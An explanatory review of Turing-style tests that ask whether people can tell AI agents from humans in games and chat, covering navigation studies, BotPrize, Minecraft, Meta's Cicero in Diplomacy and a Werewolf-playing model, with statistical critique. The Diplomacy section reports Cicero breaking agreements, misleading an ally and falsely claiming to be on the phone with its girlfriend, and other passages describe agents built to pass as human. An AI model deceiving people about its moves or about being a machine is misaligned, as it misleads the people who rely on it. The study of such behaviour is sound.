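# Telling people from AI agents by their behaviour, and how humanlike agents could be misused

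## What it means to be unable to tell an AI agent from a person

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out its own actions in an environment over many steps. Such programs play video games, hold conversations, browse websites and post in forums, and in some of these settings people cannot reliably tell them from other people. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) showed judges pairs of short video game clips side by side. In each clip a character ran across a map towards a goal, with a person controlling one character and a program controlling the other. When asked which character moved more like a human, the typical judge picked the person in half of the pairs, the rate expected from guessing.

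A complex environment is one with many possible actions and long sequences of them, such as the game map, a negotiation, a website or a discussion forum. A very simple setting gives a judge too little evidence to tell a machine from a person. In tic-tac-toe a player chooses among a handful of legal moves, and in rock-paper-scissors even random play is a sound strategy, as Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) point out in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*. It is therefore more interesting when a judge fails to spot a machine finding its way across a large 3D map than when a judge fails to spot one playing rock-paper-scissors.

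Researchers study this problem with Turing-style tests, in which judges decide whether behaviour comes from a person or a machine. The judge is usually a person but can be a model. Software that labels behaviour as coming from a person or an AI agent is called a detector. It works on a behavioural trace, which is a recorded sequence of actions, such as positions, clicks and keystrokes, with their timing. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) trained a detector that received only the character's position at each step, and it labelled 85% of new recordings correctly. Behaviour counts as humanlike when observers judge that it comes from a person, or find it as person-like as the behaviour of real people. Whether behaviour is humanlike therefore depends on what the judges believe about people and machines as well as on the behaviour itself.

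The method goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed an "imitation game" to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version that most researchers now treat as standard, the interrogator types to one person and one machine, and both try to pass for the human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, note that Turing suggested five minutes of questioning but did not specify who should judge or what they should gain by being right. He also did not set a pass mark. According to Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, later readers often let a machine pass if no more than about two-thirds of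 judges identify it, whereas Jones and Bergen require that judges do no better than guessing. In a large enough test, a machine that 60% of judges identify would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

### Realism, control and identity

People run together three different questions here. Does the behaviour look realistic? Is a person in control? And which person is it?

A game character can seem to be controlled by a human without moving as a person would in the real world. Video game players strafe, meaning that they move sideways as a tactic. Nobody walks down a street like that, but judges in the study by Milani and colleagues named strafing as something a human player would do. The two navigation experiments asked different questions. Devlin and colleagues asked which video was more likely to be human. Milani and colleagues asked which one moved more as a human would in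 the real world, because they wanted convincing game characters and were not trying to fool players about who was in control. Some of their judges answered the question about control anyway. Of the 53 written explanations the researchers sorted, 11 clearly concerned playing a video game, two clearly concerned movement in the real world, and 40 were unclear.

Deception usually depends on whether people are misled about who is in control, a person or an AI agent, rather than on how humanlike something looks or sounds. An animated film character can look entirely realistic without deceiving anyone, and a forum member who writes in a stilted, mechanical way may well be a person.

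Passing for a particular person is a stricter test than passing for human. Milani and colleagues imagine an agent that copies one player's habits so that it can take over when that player's connection drops. Such an agent would have to match a single known individual. An agent that only has to seem human can behave in many more ways, because a judge has to accept the whole range of human players, which Świechowski and Ślęzak stress is wide, from children and elderly beginners to professionals. The usual chat test applies only this looser standard, since the judge decides whether the other party is human but not whether it is the particular person the judge believes it to be.

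### How the design of a test changes its result

In an interactive test the judge can question, provoke or play with the other party, while in a third-person test the judge only sees recordings. Interaction seems to improve accuracy. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had 109 students judge 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test. The people who had held the original conversations were right 64.8% of the time, and the students who read them were right 48.6% of the time. The comparison is not clean, because the questioners came through social media and the readers were undergraduates earning course credit, each with 50 transcripts to read. The readers had trouble with modern language models, but they identified ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 85% of the time, so they were evidently paying some attention.

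Judging can be difficult for someone who is also taking part in the action. Milani and colleagues cite game studies in which players who had to judge their opponents while playing neglected either the game or the judging. Results also depend on the medium. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and listeners took even the best system for human only 31% of the time, far below the rates text models have reached.

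The task also depends on how many parties the judge faces. A judge who faces one party at a time has to compare it with a mental picture of how people behave, and may start calling everyone human or everyone a machine. A judge who must choose between two can compare them directly and knows that exactly one is a machine. Rahimov and colleagues tried both arrangements with the same small language model, using a persona prompt (written instructions to act as a particular kind of person). After a two-minute chat with a single partner, 18 of 41 judges (44%) recognised the machine. After five minutes with a machine and a person side by side, 22 of 31 (71%) did.

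The side-by-side comparison may not explain the difference, because the researchers also lengthened the conversation, screened out inattentive participants with a quiz, enlisted the human partner to help the judge, and paid for correct answers. These results can't separate the effects of those changes. The 44% is also hard to interpret because every partner in the short test was a machine, so a judge would have scored 100% by always answering "AI" and zero by always answering "human". Other experiments are looser and closer to an ordinary group chat. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and language models in rooms of four for three minutes and did not tell the participants how many of each there were.

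More time should help the judge, but the evidence is mixed. Rahimov and colleagues cite a test without a time limit in which judges caught the model GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. Jones and Bergen raised their limit from five minutes to fifteen, and judges still did no better than guessing against models with a persona prompt. The models and prompts differed between these tests, so they do not show how much the extra time helps. Longer encounters can also lead judges to mistake more real people for artificial agents. Knorr, Bremer and colleagues (2025), in *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents*, had participants mirror a partner's movements in virtual reality and then say whether the partner was human or artificial. Participants called 17% of their human partners artificial in short trials and 28% in long ones. Practice over repeated encounters may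 help more than extra time in a single one. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a classroom game in which pupils got better at finding the AI from round to round and started from a higher level on the second day.

Results probably also depend on what the judge expects. The judges in Jones and Bergen's study knew that one of their two partners was an AI, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Outside a laboratory, most people aren't watching for AI, and few experiments reproduce that condition. One exception is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), in which Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues told 22 participants that both of their chat partners were human when one was a language model. Warning judges probably helps them detect machines, but it may also make them mistake people for machines. In the virtual-reality study, half of the trials paired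 two humans, but participants on average believed that machines were in the majority.

In most tests, judges have almost nothing to gain or lose by their answer. Rahimov and colleagues paid judges 50 cents and doubled it for those who were right, and Jones and Bergen list incentives among the things future work should vary. A 50-cent bonus is a poor substitute for the risk of losing one's savings, and researchers have largely not measured how people judge when they could lose something serious.

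### Reading the numbers

The chance level is the share of answers a judge would get right by guessing. It is 50% when the judge picks one of two, and would be 25% if the judge had to find one machine among four players.

Scores vary from sample to sample, and a confidence interval expresses this variation as a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Undergraduates in Jones and Bergen's study chose the language model LLaMa-3.1-405B as the human over the real person in 49 of 108 games, or 45%. Treating the games as independent gives a 95% interval of about 36% to 55%.

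That interval includes 50%, so the result does not differ significantly from chance. But it also includes 40%, which would mean that judges correctly identify the real person 60% of the time. The data are therefore consistent with guessing, but they don't show that judges do no better or worse than chance. To show that, the data would have to rule out every rate far enough from 50% to matter.

The smaller the study, the less a non-significant result shows that judges cannot tell agents from people. If a judge gets seven out of ten right, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 93%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. The same accuracy over 1,000 trials would be clear evidence that the judge can tell. If every non-significant result counts as a pass, a researcher can make the test easier to pass by recruiting fewer judges.

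Milani and colleagues used a rule of this kind, under which an agent passed if the 95% interval around the median judge's accuracy included 50%. When they repeatedly resampled their data with 50 judges at a time, the interval averaged 44% to 63%, so a typical judge could still have had some skill. With all 92 judges, the interval narrowed to exactly 50%. This does not prove that judges were only guessing, because each judge saw only six pairs and could score only in steps of one-sixth, and the median of such coarse scores can stay at 50% even when the average differs.

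A researcher who wants to show equality has to say beforehand what range of scores would count as equal, 45% to 55% for example, and then collect enough judgements for the whole confidence interval to fit inside that range. This takes close to 400 independent judgements even if the score is exactly 50%. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their criterion "requires confirming a null result", and they included ELIZA as a safeguard against careless judges. Judges picked the human over ELIZA in 77% of games, which shows that they were not choosing at random but does not narrow the interval.

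Judges can also score well below chance. In the same study, they took GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, for the human in 73% of games. The judges were usually wrong, but the model and the people were still distinguishable, because a judge who reversed every choice would have been right 73% of the time.

An accuracy figure also does not show which mistakes the judges made. The false positive rate is the share of real people whom a judge or detector wrongly labels as AI agents. In the experiment by Knorr and colleagues it was 26%, and the same judges mistook 27% of the AI agents for people. Listeners make mistakes about real people in speech too. In *Human or Machine?* they judged real people to be human in at most 87% of English dialogues and 70% of Chinese ones.

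The base rate is the share of all accounts, players or visits that are AI agents. A test that pairs one person with one agent fixes it at 50%. In an online game with two agents among 100 players, it is 2%, and a detector that labels everybody a person would be right 98% of the time while catching no agents. When agents are that rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag more people than agents.

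Being unable to tell an AI agent from a person matters for misuse because people decide whom to trust partly on the assumption that they are dealing with a person. Jones and Bergen warn that models able to pass for people could spread misinformation or trick people into giving away money or information. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of romance-scam operations and found that these organisations already use language models widely.

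## Judging who is steering a game character: the Navigation Turing Test

Researchers ran Turing-style tests on game characters more than a decade before the navigation experiments. Świechowski and Ślęzak trace the practice to BotPrize, a contest that Philip Hingston proposed in 2008. Entrants wrote bots, programs that take a player's place, for Unreal Tournament 2004, a shooting game in which players score by killing one another. MIT Technology Review reported that in an early edition the organisers switched off the chat so that judges could use only the characters' behaviour. Each judge fought one person and one bot for 10 to 15 minutes and then tried to tell them apart. By 2012 the judging took place during the match, and every player carried a "judging gun" to tag opponents as human or bot. A bot's humanness rating was the share of tags it received that marked it as human, and it needed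 a rating above 50% to win the grand prize.

No bot managed this until 2012, when two did. *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, lists the ratings for all the entries. MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, got 52.2%, and the three researchers' own bot, UT^2, got 51.9%. The next best bot got 36.0%. MirrorBot was tagged "human" in 12 of only 23 judgements, and UT^2 in 14 of 27. The 95% interval for MirrorBot's rating runs from about 31% to 73%. Miikkulainen told UT Austin News, in *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012), that the result was "not a fluke", and UT^2 had won a warm-up contest the month before, but the final alone had too few judgements to settle the matter.

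The human players in 2012 had an average humanness rating of 40%. Judges mistook them for bots more often than not, so a bot that behaved exactly as they did would probably have missed the prize.

Both winning bots owed their ratings to some study of what makes a player look human. When Schrum and colleagues let a bot's fighting skills evolve freely, it tended towards perfect aim, which marks it as a machine, so they made its aim worse when it moved fast or shot from far away. They also had it replay recorded movements of human players when it got stuck, and chase particular enemies out of apparent spite. Mora, Gutiérrez-Rodríguez and Fernández-Leiva explain in *Optimising Humanness* that MirrorBot classed any opponent who did not attack as a probable judge, recorded that opponent's aim, steps and jumps, and played them back after a short delay. The paper *MirrorBot* argues that this mirroring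 raised the bot's rating.

Mirroring works on a judge who is in the game and sees their own habits copied. In 2014 the organisers gave half the weight in the judging to outside viewers who watched videos of the matches. Mora and colleagues call this a harder system of evaluation. MirrorBot won again, but this time it fell short of the 50% mark.

### A run across a map

In a gunfight, a judge sees aim, tactics and movement together, so it is hard to tell which of them revealed a bot. Devlin and colleagues, who mainly wanted to automate the judge, tested movement alone. They took a map from a modern commercial game, roughly 500 by 320 metres, and disabled attacks and special abilities. A character started on an island beside the map, jumped across, and ran to one of 16 goals, which the game picked at random and marked with blue containers. People took 26 seconds or less on average.

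Seven people, from casual to advanced players, made 140 recordings. All of them knew the map well. The researchers used 100 recordings from four of the players to train their detectors and kept the 40 from the other three for testing. The players stopped each recording by hand, so their characters stood still for a moment at the end. The researchers cut the last one to three seconds of every human clip to remove this giveaway.

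Both agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn it more reward. Each agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal and one point for reaching it. It lost one point for dying, which could happen if it ran off the edge of the map, and a hundredth of a point for every step. Neither agent was rewarded for moving like a person. The "symbolic" agent received only a few numbers, such as its own position and the direction and distance of the goal. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image of how far away things were. The researchers expected the hybrid agent to look more human because its information was closer to what a player sees on the screen.

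Sixty employees, 30 for each agent, watched six pairs of clips, with a person in one clip and the agent in the other, and chose the one more likely to be human. On average, they were right 84% of the time with the hybrid agent and 77% with the symbolic one. Both groups also compared the agents with each other and mostly judged the hybrid more human, in 78% of cases in one group and 62% in the other. So the hybrid agent seemed more human than the symbolic one when the two were compared directly, but it was, if anything, easier to tell from a person. The difference in accuracy is small and may not mean much. Clip length may also have contributed to it. When Milani and colleagues later repeated the comparison, their symbolic clips averaged 8.3 seconds and their hybrid clips 15.3, so judges saw more of the hybrid agent.

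### Correcting three faults

Milani and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, watched clips of both agents and looked for behaviour that might have given them away. They found that the agents swung the camera wildly or turned suddenly, often ran into walls, and sometimes moved more slowly than expected.

The researchers then built a third agent, the "reward-shaping" agent, by making only two changes to the hybrid agent. The first was to the reward. The new agent lost points whenever the camera angle changed by more than a set amount between steps. It also lost 0.05 for each collision with a wall, so 20 collisions would cancel the point it earned for arriving, and 0.01 for each step in which it covered too little ground. The second change was to the steering. The earlier agents could turn only by 30, 45 or 90 degrees to either side, which made their movement jerky. The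 new one could turn by 18, 36, 45, 54, 72 or 90 degrees, which raised the number of available actions from 8 to 14.

The researchers trained the new agent with a few hand-picked penalties instead of recordings of people, and they point out that designers without a background in machine learning could set such penalties themselves. By the end of training, all three agents took about 12 seconds to reach the goal, so a difference in skill can't explain why judges found one more human than another.

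The researchers recruited judges on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They accepted only adults in the United States with a good record on the site, and paid a bonus for careful answers. Fifty judges saw the symbolic agent, 50 saw the hybrid and 92 saw the new one, always beside a person running to the same goal. Each judge watched six pairs of clips, chose one clip from each pair, explained the choice in writing and said how certain they were. The instructions told judges to assume that the human was a competent player who knew the map. The judges did not find out whether their choices were right.

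| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | Middle half of judges | Median certainty (1 = extremely certain, 5 = extremely uncertain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 2.17 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 1.92 |
| Reward-shaping | 92 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 2.17 |

The typical judge got five out of six pairs right against either of the older agents and three out of six against the new one. The penalties and the finer turns are the obvious explanation, since nothing else about the agent had changed, although the human clips shown beside it were different. Nobody tested the two changes separately, so it is unclear whether the finer turns would have been enough without the penalties.

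### What the judges looked for

Two of the researchers sorted 395 of the written explanations from people who judged the hybrid and reward-shaping agents. Judges mentioned smoothness of movement most often. They also considered whether the character seemed to know where it was going and whether it responded to its surroundings, for example by keeping to paths or picking up useful items. Some mentioned collisions, some compared the character's play with their own, and some cited only a feeling.

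Judges gave much the same mix of reasons for both agents. People seem to apply a fixed idea of how a human moves to whatever they see. The researchers note that treating the jerkier character as the agent only works if the agent hasn't been made to move more smoothly than the person.

Accurate and inaccurate judges relied on the same features but drew different conclusions from them. Judges who got at least five pairs right tended to call the human character smooth. Those who did worse were more likely to take smoothness as a sign of AI, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. Milani and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about what AI can do affect their judgments. This is plausible, but the comparison mixes judges of two different agents. Going by the table above, judges of the hybrid agent were at least twice as likely to get five pairs right, and the hybrid was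 the jerky one of the two. Some accurate judges may therefore have done better only because their agent was easier to identify.

Judges reported how familiar they were with action games in general and with this game, but neither measure detectably predicted their accuracy against any of the three agents. Together, the two measures accounted for at most 6% of the variation between judges. The researchers suspect that running from one place to another is too ordinary for expertise to matter, since everyone has seen people walk and run. They expect expertise to matter in the full game. With six pairs per judge, the study could also have missed a modest advantage.

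The judges' certainty was a poor guide to their accuracy. Those who assessed the new agent got half their pairs right, while those who assessed the symbolic agent got five-sixths right, yet both groups were equally certain, with a median close to "somewhat certain". People who mistake an agent for a person may not realize they are guessing.

### How much a median of 0.50 shows

The median on which Milani and colleagues based their pass rule can stay at 0.50 even when judges have some real skill, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose every judge has the same probability *p* of being right about any one of the six pairs, and that the pairs are independent. The probability of getting exactly *k* right is then

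C(6, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(6 − *k*),

where C(6, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of six. For a judge who guesses, *p* is 0.5, and the probability of three or fewer right answers is (1 + 6 + 15 + 20) / 64, or 65.6%. As long as this probability stays above 50%, the typical judge gets no more than three right. Better judges bring it down, but slowly:

| True accuracy per pair | Judges expected to get three or fewer right | Expected median score |
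|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.6% | 3 of 6 |
| 55% | 55.8% | 3 of 6 |
| 58% | 49.7% | 4 of 6 |
| 60% | 45.6% | 4 of 6 |
| 65% | 35.3% | 4 of 6 |

The median moves off 0.50 only when true accuracy reaches about 58%. Judges who were right 57% of the time would have a modest but real ability to spot the agent, yet the median would still be 0.50. The pass rule is even more lenient, because an agent passes as long as the interval includes 0.50. By the same calculation, an agent that 92 judges could spot in 60% of pairs would pass about four times out of five.

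The published figures suggest that the judges' accuracy was below 58%. The interval for the median has both ends at 0.50, and resampling the scores gives that result only if at least about 56 of the 92 judges got three or fewer of their six trials right. At a true accuracy of 58%, about 46 judges would be expected to score that low. The judges' real accuracy was therefore probably within a few points of guessing, unless a skilled minority raised the average. The mean would be a more direct test, but the study's summary of accuracy gives the median instead. Judges with an accuracy of 58% would have been right about 320 times in the 552 trials, compared with 276 for guessing, and a difference that large would be unlikely to occur by chance.

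The small number of clips is a more serious limit than the number of judges. All 92 judges saw the same six pairs, so recruiting more judges would make the result more precise for those six runs but would reveal nothing about the agent's other runs, of which the researchers had recorded 100. The human clips also came from a small pool of players in the earlier study. With other players, or six less favourable runs by the agent, the result could have been different.

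Some judges took the question to be about the real world and others about a video game, which may also have pushed accuracy towards 50%. One judge ruled out a character because a real person jumping from such a height would have been badly hurt. Another thought a brief bump into a wall suggested a distracted player. Two such judges can notice the same things in a clip and give opposite answers, which makes their combined score look like guessing. This cannot be the whole explanation, because judges asked the same question about the older agents had a median accuracy of 0.83. That is close to the accuracy of the employees in the 2021 study, who were asked which clip was more likely to be human.

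Judges in the navigation study could pause and replay the clips, but they could not interfere. Milani and colleagues suggest that a more demanding test might let judges change the camera angle or block the agent's path, since an agent that runs smoothly to a goal may behave strangely when somebody stands in its way. It is easier to see how much live questioning helps in conversation, where researchers have run such tests many times. The setting also left out most of the game, because it had no opponents or teammates, while a full match has two teams of four fighting over the map.

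The researchers were not trying to fool players, so the study is weak evidence about what an agent could do if its makers set out to deceive. Such makers would presumably add tactical movements such as strafing, which Milani and colleagues expect would make an agent more likely to pass as human. Watching for whatever gives the agent away and penalising it would work equally well for deception, and would need no data from real players.

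### Longer tasks and newer agents

Results from Minecraft, a game of exploring and building with blocks, suggest the opposite. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a separate study with the same first author, collected 3,049 comparisons from 65 judges who had passed a short quiz about the game. In each comparison, a judge watched two players attempt the same task: finding a cave, making a waterfall and taking a picture of it, penning a pair of farm animals, or building a house that matched the surrounding village. The players were the 13 best entries in a 2022 competition, a simple program that imitated human recordings, a program that acted at random, and two human experts who were also co-authors.

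The judges decided, among other things, which player seemed more human-like "rather than a bot or computer player", which is close to asking who was in control. The researchers compared the people with the two best entries, the imitating program and the random one. No program did better than the people on humanlikeness or any other quality the judges rated.

The programs were also far worse at the tasks. On a combined scale of task success, the two people scored 2.43 and 2.17, and the best program scored 0.73. A player who wanders and never finds the cave doesn't look much like an expert who finds it, even if each step looks natural. In the navigation study, the researchers had ruled this out by training all agents to the same level. The programs also had more time to make mistakes in the Minecraft tasks. People took six and a half minutes on average to build the house, about thirty times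 as long as a run across the map.

The two results are therefore compatible. An agent could pass for a person in a short, familiar movement at which it was fully competent, while agents of the same period were recognisable as agents over several minutes of planning and building. The Minecraft programs date from 2022, so their failures are weak evidence of what agents can do at the end of 2026.

Developers have since found new ways to make agents more humanlike, but recent studies in which people judge the results are few and small. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot hand to open doors, hammer nails, twirl a pen and move a ball. They cut recordings of people doing these tasks into short sequences, condensed them into a limited set of typical movements, and let the agent choose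 only from that set. The agent still learned by reward when to use each movement. Judges easily recognised ordinary reinforcement-learning agents as machines but struggled to tell these agents from people. The method needed little data, with only 25 human recordings for each task. As in the navigation study, judges watched only short, simple movements, and controlling a robot hand is quite different from playing a game with other people.

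*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026), a study from the game company Electronic Arts and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, had 15 participants play against three kinds of agent. The matches were two against two, and each team tried to hold a zone on the map. The first kind of agent used a language model that chose, about twice a second, whether each of two characters should head for the zone, fight, defend or retreat, based on the state of the game. Separately trained programs carried out the movements. The second kind followed hand-written rules, and the third was a single program that had learned the whole game by reinforcement learning.

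Nine of the 15 participants chose the team led by the language model as the most humanlike, five chose the reinforcement-learning program and one chose the hand-written rules. Participants liked that the winning team varied its tactics and seemed to adapt to them. The result clearly counts against the hand-written rules, but the nine-to-five split between the other two could easily be chance. Even the preferred team averaged only 2.8 for humanlikeness on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral. Hösch and colleagues think that participants may have rated all three lower because they knew they were playing against AI. No team of people played under the same conditions for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how far the agents fell short of real players.

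Other developers who aim for humanlike play have not reported whether people find their agents humanlike. *Digital Player* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company NetEase, describes a language-model agent for Unciv, a strategy game in which players lead civilisations through trade, diplomacy and war. The researchers invited a hundred players to an internal trial and built a tool for players to rate how human the agent seems. In their published experiments, however, they left out human evaluators to make the results easier to reproduce, and scored the agents on the strength of their civilisations and their success in bargaining and deception.

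The 2023 run across a map thus still appears to be the clearest case of a video game agent that judges could not tell from a person, and it covers about 12 seconds of movement. A test of present-day agents would need whole matches, real players among the opponents, and participants who do not know which opponents are human. Wang and colleagues already plan to withhold that knowledge in future trials by having their agents pose as human players, down to their usernames. The purpose is harmless. People behave differently when they know they are playing against a machine, which biases the data.

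## Games of alliance and lying: Diplomacy, Werewolf and a classroom test

An agent that runs across a map only has to move like a person for a few seconds. In a game of alliances or hidden roles, it also has to write messages that fit what it does afterwards. It makes plans with other players, keeps or breaks promises, and in some games votes. The other players watch it closely because any player may be lying.

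Players who watch for lies may not be watching for machines. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, found that a model reading game transcripts was worse at identifying the secret killers when the language model GPT-4o played them than when people did. This finding shows how well GPT-4o hid its role, not whether it seemed human.

### Cicero, an agent that negotiates

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom controls a European power just before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. A unit usually needs support to push another out of a region, and that support often has to come from another player, so players need allies. Agreements are not binding, so a player can promise to help a neighbour and attack instead,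 and the neighbour finds out only after orders are final.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play Diplomacy. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning program. The researchers trained the language model on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games so that it wrote like Diplomacy players. A model that only imitates messages may propose illegal or foolish moves, so the researchers labelled each training message with the planned moves it seemed to be about, both the sender's and the receiver's. They called these moves "intents". The model learned to write messages that fitted given intents, and the planning program supplied the intents during a game.

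Before each message, the program predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation so far, and chose a good move for Cicero in response. It then picked whichever of the receiver's likely moves would help Cicero most. The language model wrote a message to fit both moves. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave away too much to an enemy. The program revised the plan each time Cicero sent or received a message, and Cicero played the latest version at the end of the turn.

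When it chose its own move, Cicero looked for the action *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + *λ* log *τ*(*a*),

where *u*(*a*) is how well Cicero could expect to do after that action and *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a human player would take it after the same conversation. The second term favours moves that fit what Cicero has already written. Its weight *λ* was only 0.003, less than the program used when predicting other players. Bakhtin and colleagues chose the smaller weight so that Cicero could depart from the expected move when another was better.

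Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%. No message during the games suggested that anyone thought they were playing with an AI. After one game, a player mentioned in a chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread.

Nobody asked the players which of them they thought was a machine, so this was not a Turing-style test, and some may have had unspoken doubts. Each negotiation lasted only five minutes, which left them little time to think. Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans or misread the board. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players overlooked these mistakes because they were in a hurry and people make similar ones.

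The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but not that an AI was in these particular games. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for this omission. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In their earlier experiments with a version of Diplomacy without messages, some players had tried to find the agent so they could attack it. Meta told all the participants about Cicero after the research ended.

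### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and its design partly supports this. Cicero based its messages about the current turn on the move it planned to make at that moment. The program that labelled the training messages had learned only from exchanges in which players seemed to mean what they wrote.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read transcripts of the games and disagreed in *AI Deception*. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, as Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to attack first. Park and colleagues call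 Cicero "an expert liar" and reject a statement by Mike Lewis, one of its developers, that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

The two sides partly mean different things by honesty. Meta's safeguard concerned what Cicero planned when it wrote a message. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, a definition that does not require an AI system to have beliefs or intentions. Cicero might promise support and plan to give it, then change its plan two messages later without telling the other player. The promise would have been honest when Cicero made it, but the other player would now have a false belief that benefits Cicero.

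Park and colleagues point out that Cicero's agreement with Germany came before its promise to England, so a change of plan does not explain the North Sea case. Gaps in Cicero's design may explain it. The planning program supplied intents only for the current turn. Intents for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, who often lie in Diplomacy. In a test, the filter against messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65% of them. Cicero also did not work out how a message would affect a relationship over several turns, so although England was misled, Park and colleagues' term "premeditated deception" may overstate Cicero's foresight.

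*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence of how often this happened than a few striking transcripts can. The researchers ran two dozen new games between Cicero and people, and developed ways to measure deception and persuasion. They counted a broken commitment whenever a player agreed to a move and then did not order it, whatever the reason. They also asked players to mark messages as lies. Cicero won nearly every game, but it was less persuasive than the people. It deceived them, but apparently less than they deceived each other. Both "never intentionally backstab" and "expert liar" were therefore too strong.

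Cicero's victories also didn't depend much on its messages. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let only some copies send messages. The most useful kind of messaging gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while playing as France rather than Russia gained it 2.8. Messages might matter more against people, but these results suggest that Cicero won mainly through good tactics, and that an agent can pass for a person and win without being especially persuasive.

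Park and colleagues also report a lie unrelated to troop movements. After a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Diplomacy players accept that an ally may lie about an attack, but they have not agreed to be misled about whether the ally is a person. Cicero's intents covered only moves in the game, so they did not keep such remarks truthful.

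### Werewolf, and how often a guess would be right

In Werewolf some players have to lie about who they are. *Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a version with nine players. Three are werewolves, who know one another, and six are villagers, who know only their own role. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, and each day the survivors speak in turn and vote to remove someone. Three of the villagers have special powers. The Seer, for example, can check each night whether one player is a werewolf. The villagers win by removing all the werewolves, so a werewolf has to pass for a villager every day. Some do this by claiming to be the Seer.

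Ye and colleagues trained a language model called MaKTO for this game. They first trained an existing 72-billion-parameter model on games in which 17 experienced players wrote down their reasons for their speeches, votes and night-time actions. They then had various models play together and labelled individual choices as desirable or unacceptable. A werewolf's speech was desirable if the others did not vote the speaker out, and a speech that contradicted known facts was unacceptable. Further training made desirable choices more likely and unacceptable ones less likely. None of these labels directly rewarded the model for sounding human.

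Fourteen people, who had each played more than 1,000 games, then played 50 games with AI agents. In 20 of these, MaKTO controlled all the villagers or all the werewolves, and it won 12. In the other 30, people and several models played in mixed groups. Every person had to label every other participant as human or AI. They correctly labelled GPT-4o as AI 76.6% of the time and MaKTO 48.9%.

Ye and colleagues describe 48.9% as below chance, which assumes a chance level of 50%. But the share of AI agents among the eight players whom each person judged varied a great deal:

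| Type of game | People playing | AI agents among the other eight | Share of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaKTO as all the villagers | 3 | 6 | 75% |
| MaKTO as all the werewolves | 6 | 3 | 37.5% |
| Mixed group, fewest people | 2 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Mixed group, most people | 7 | 2 | 25% |

Across the 20 games in which MaKTO controlled a whole side, these differences cancel out. Ten games with three people judging six agents give 180 judgements of agents, and ten games with six people judging three agents give another 180. People made 720 judgements in total, so exactly half were about agents. In the mixed games, the share would be about 48% if every number of people from two to seven was equally common. So a chance level of about 50% is reasonable for the experiment as a whole, though not for any single game.

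Even so, 48.9% does not establish that MaKTO passed for human. The figure covers only judgements of MaKTO, so it also depends on how readily the players called anyone an AI. Ye and colleagues do not report the false positive rate, which is how often players mistook real people for AI. If that rate was also about 49%, the players could not tell MaKTO from a person, but if it was only 20%, MaKTO still stood out clearly.

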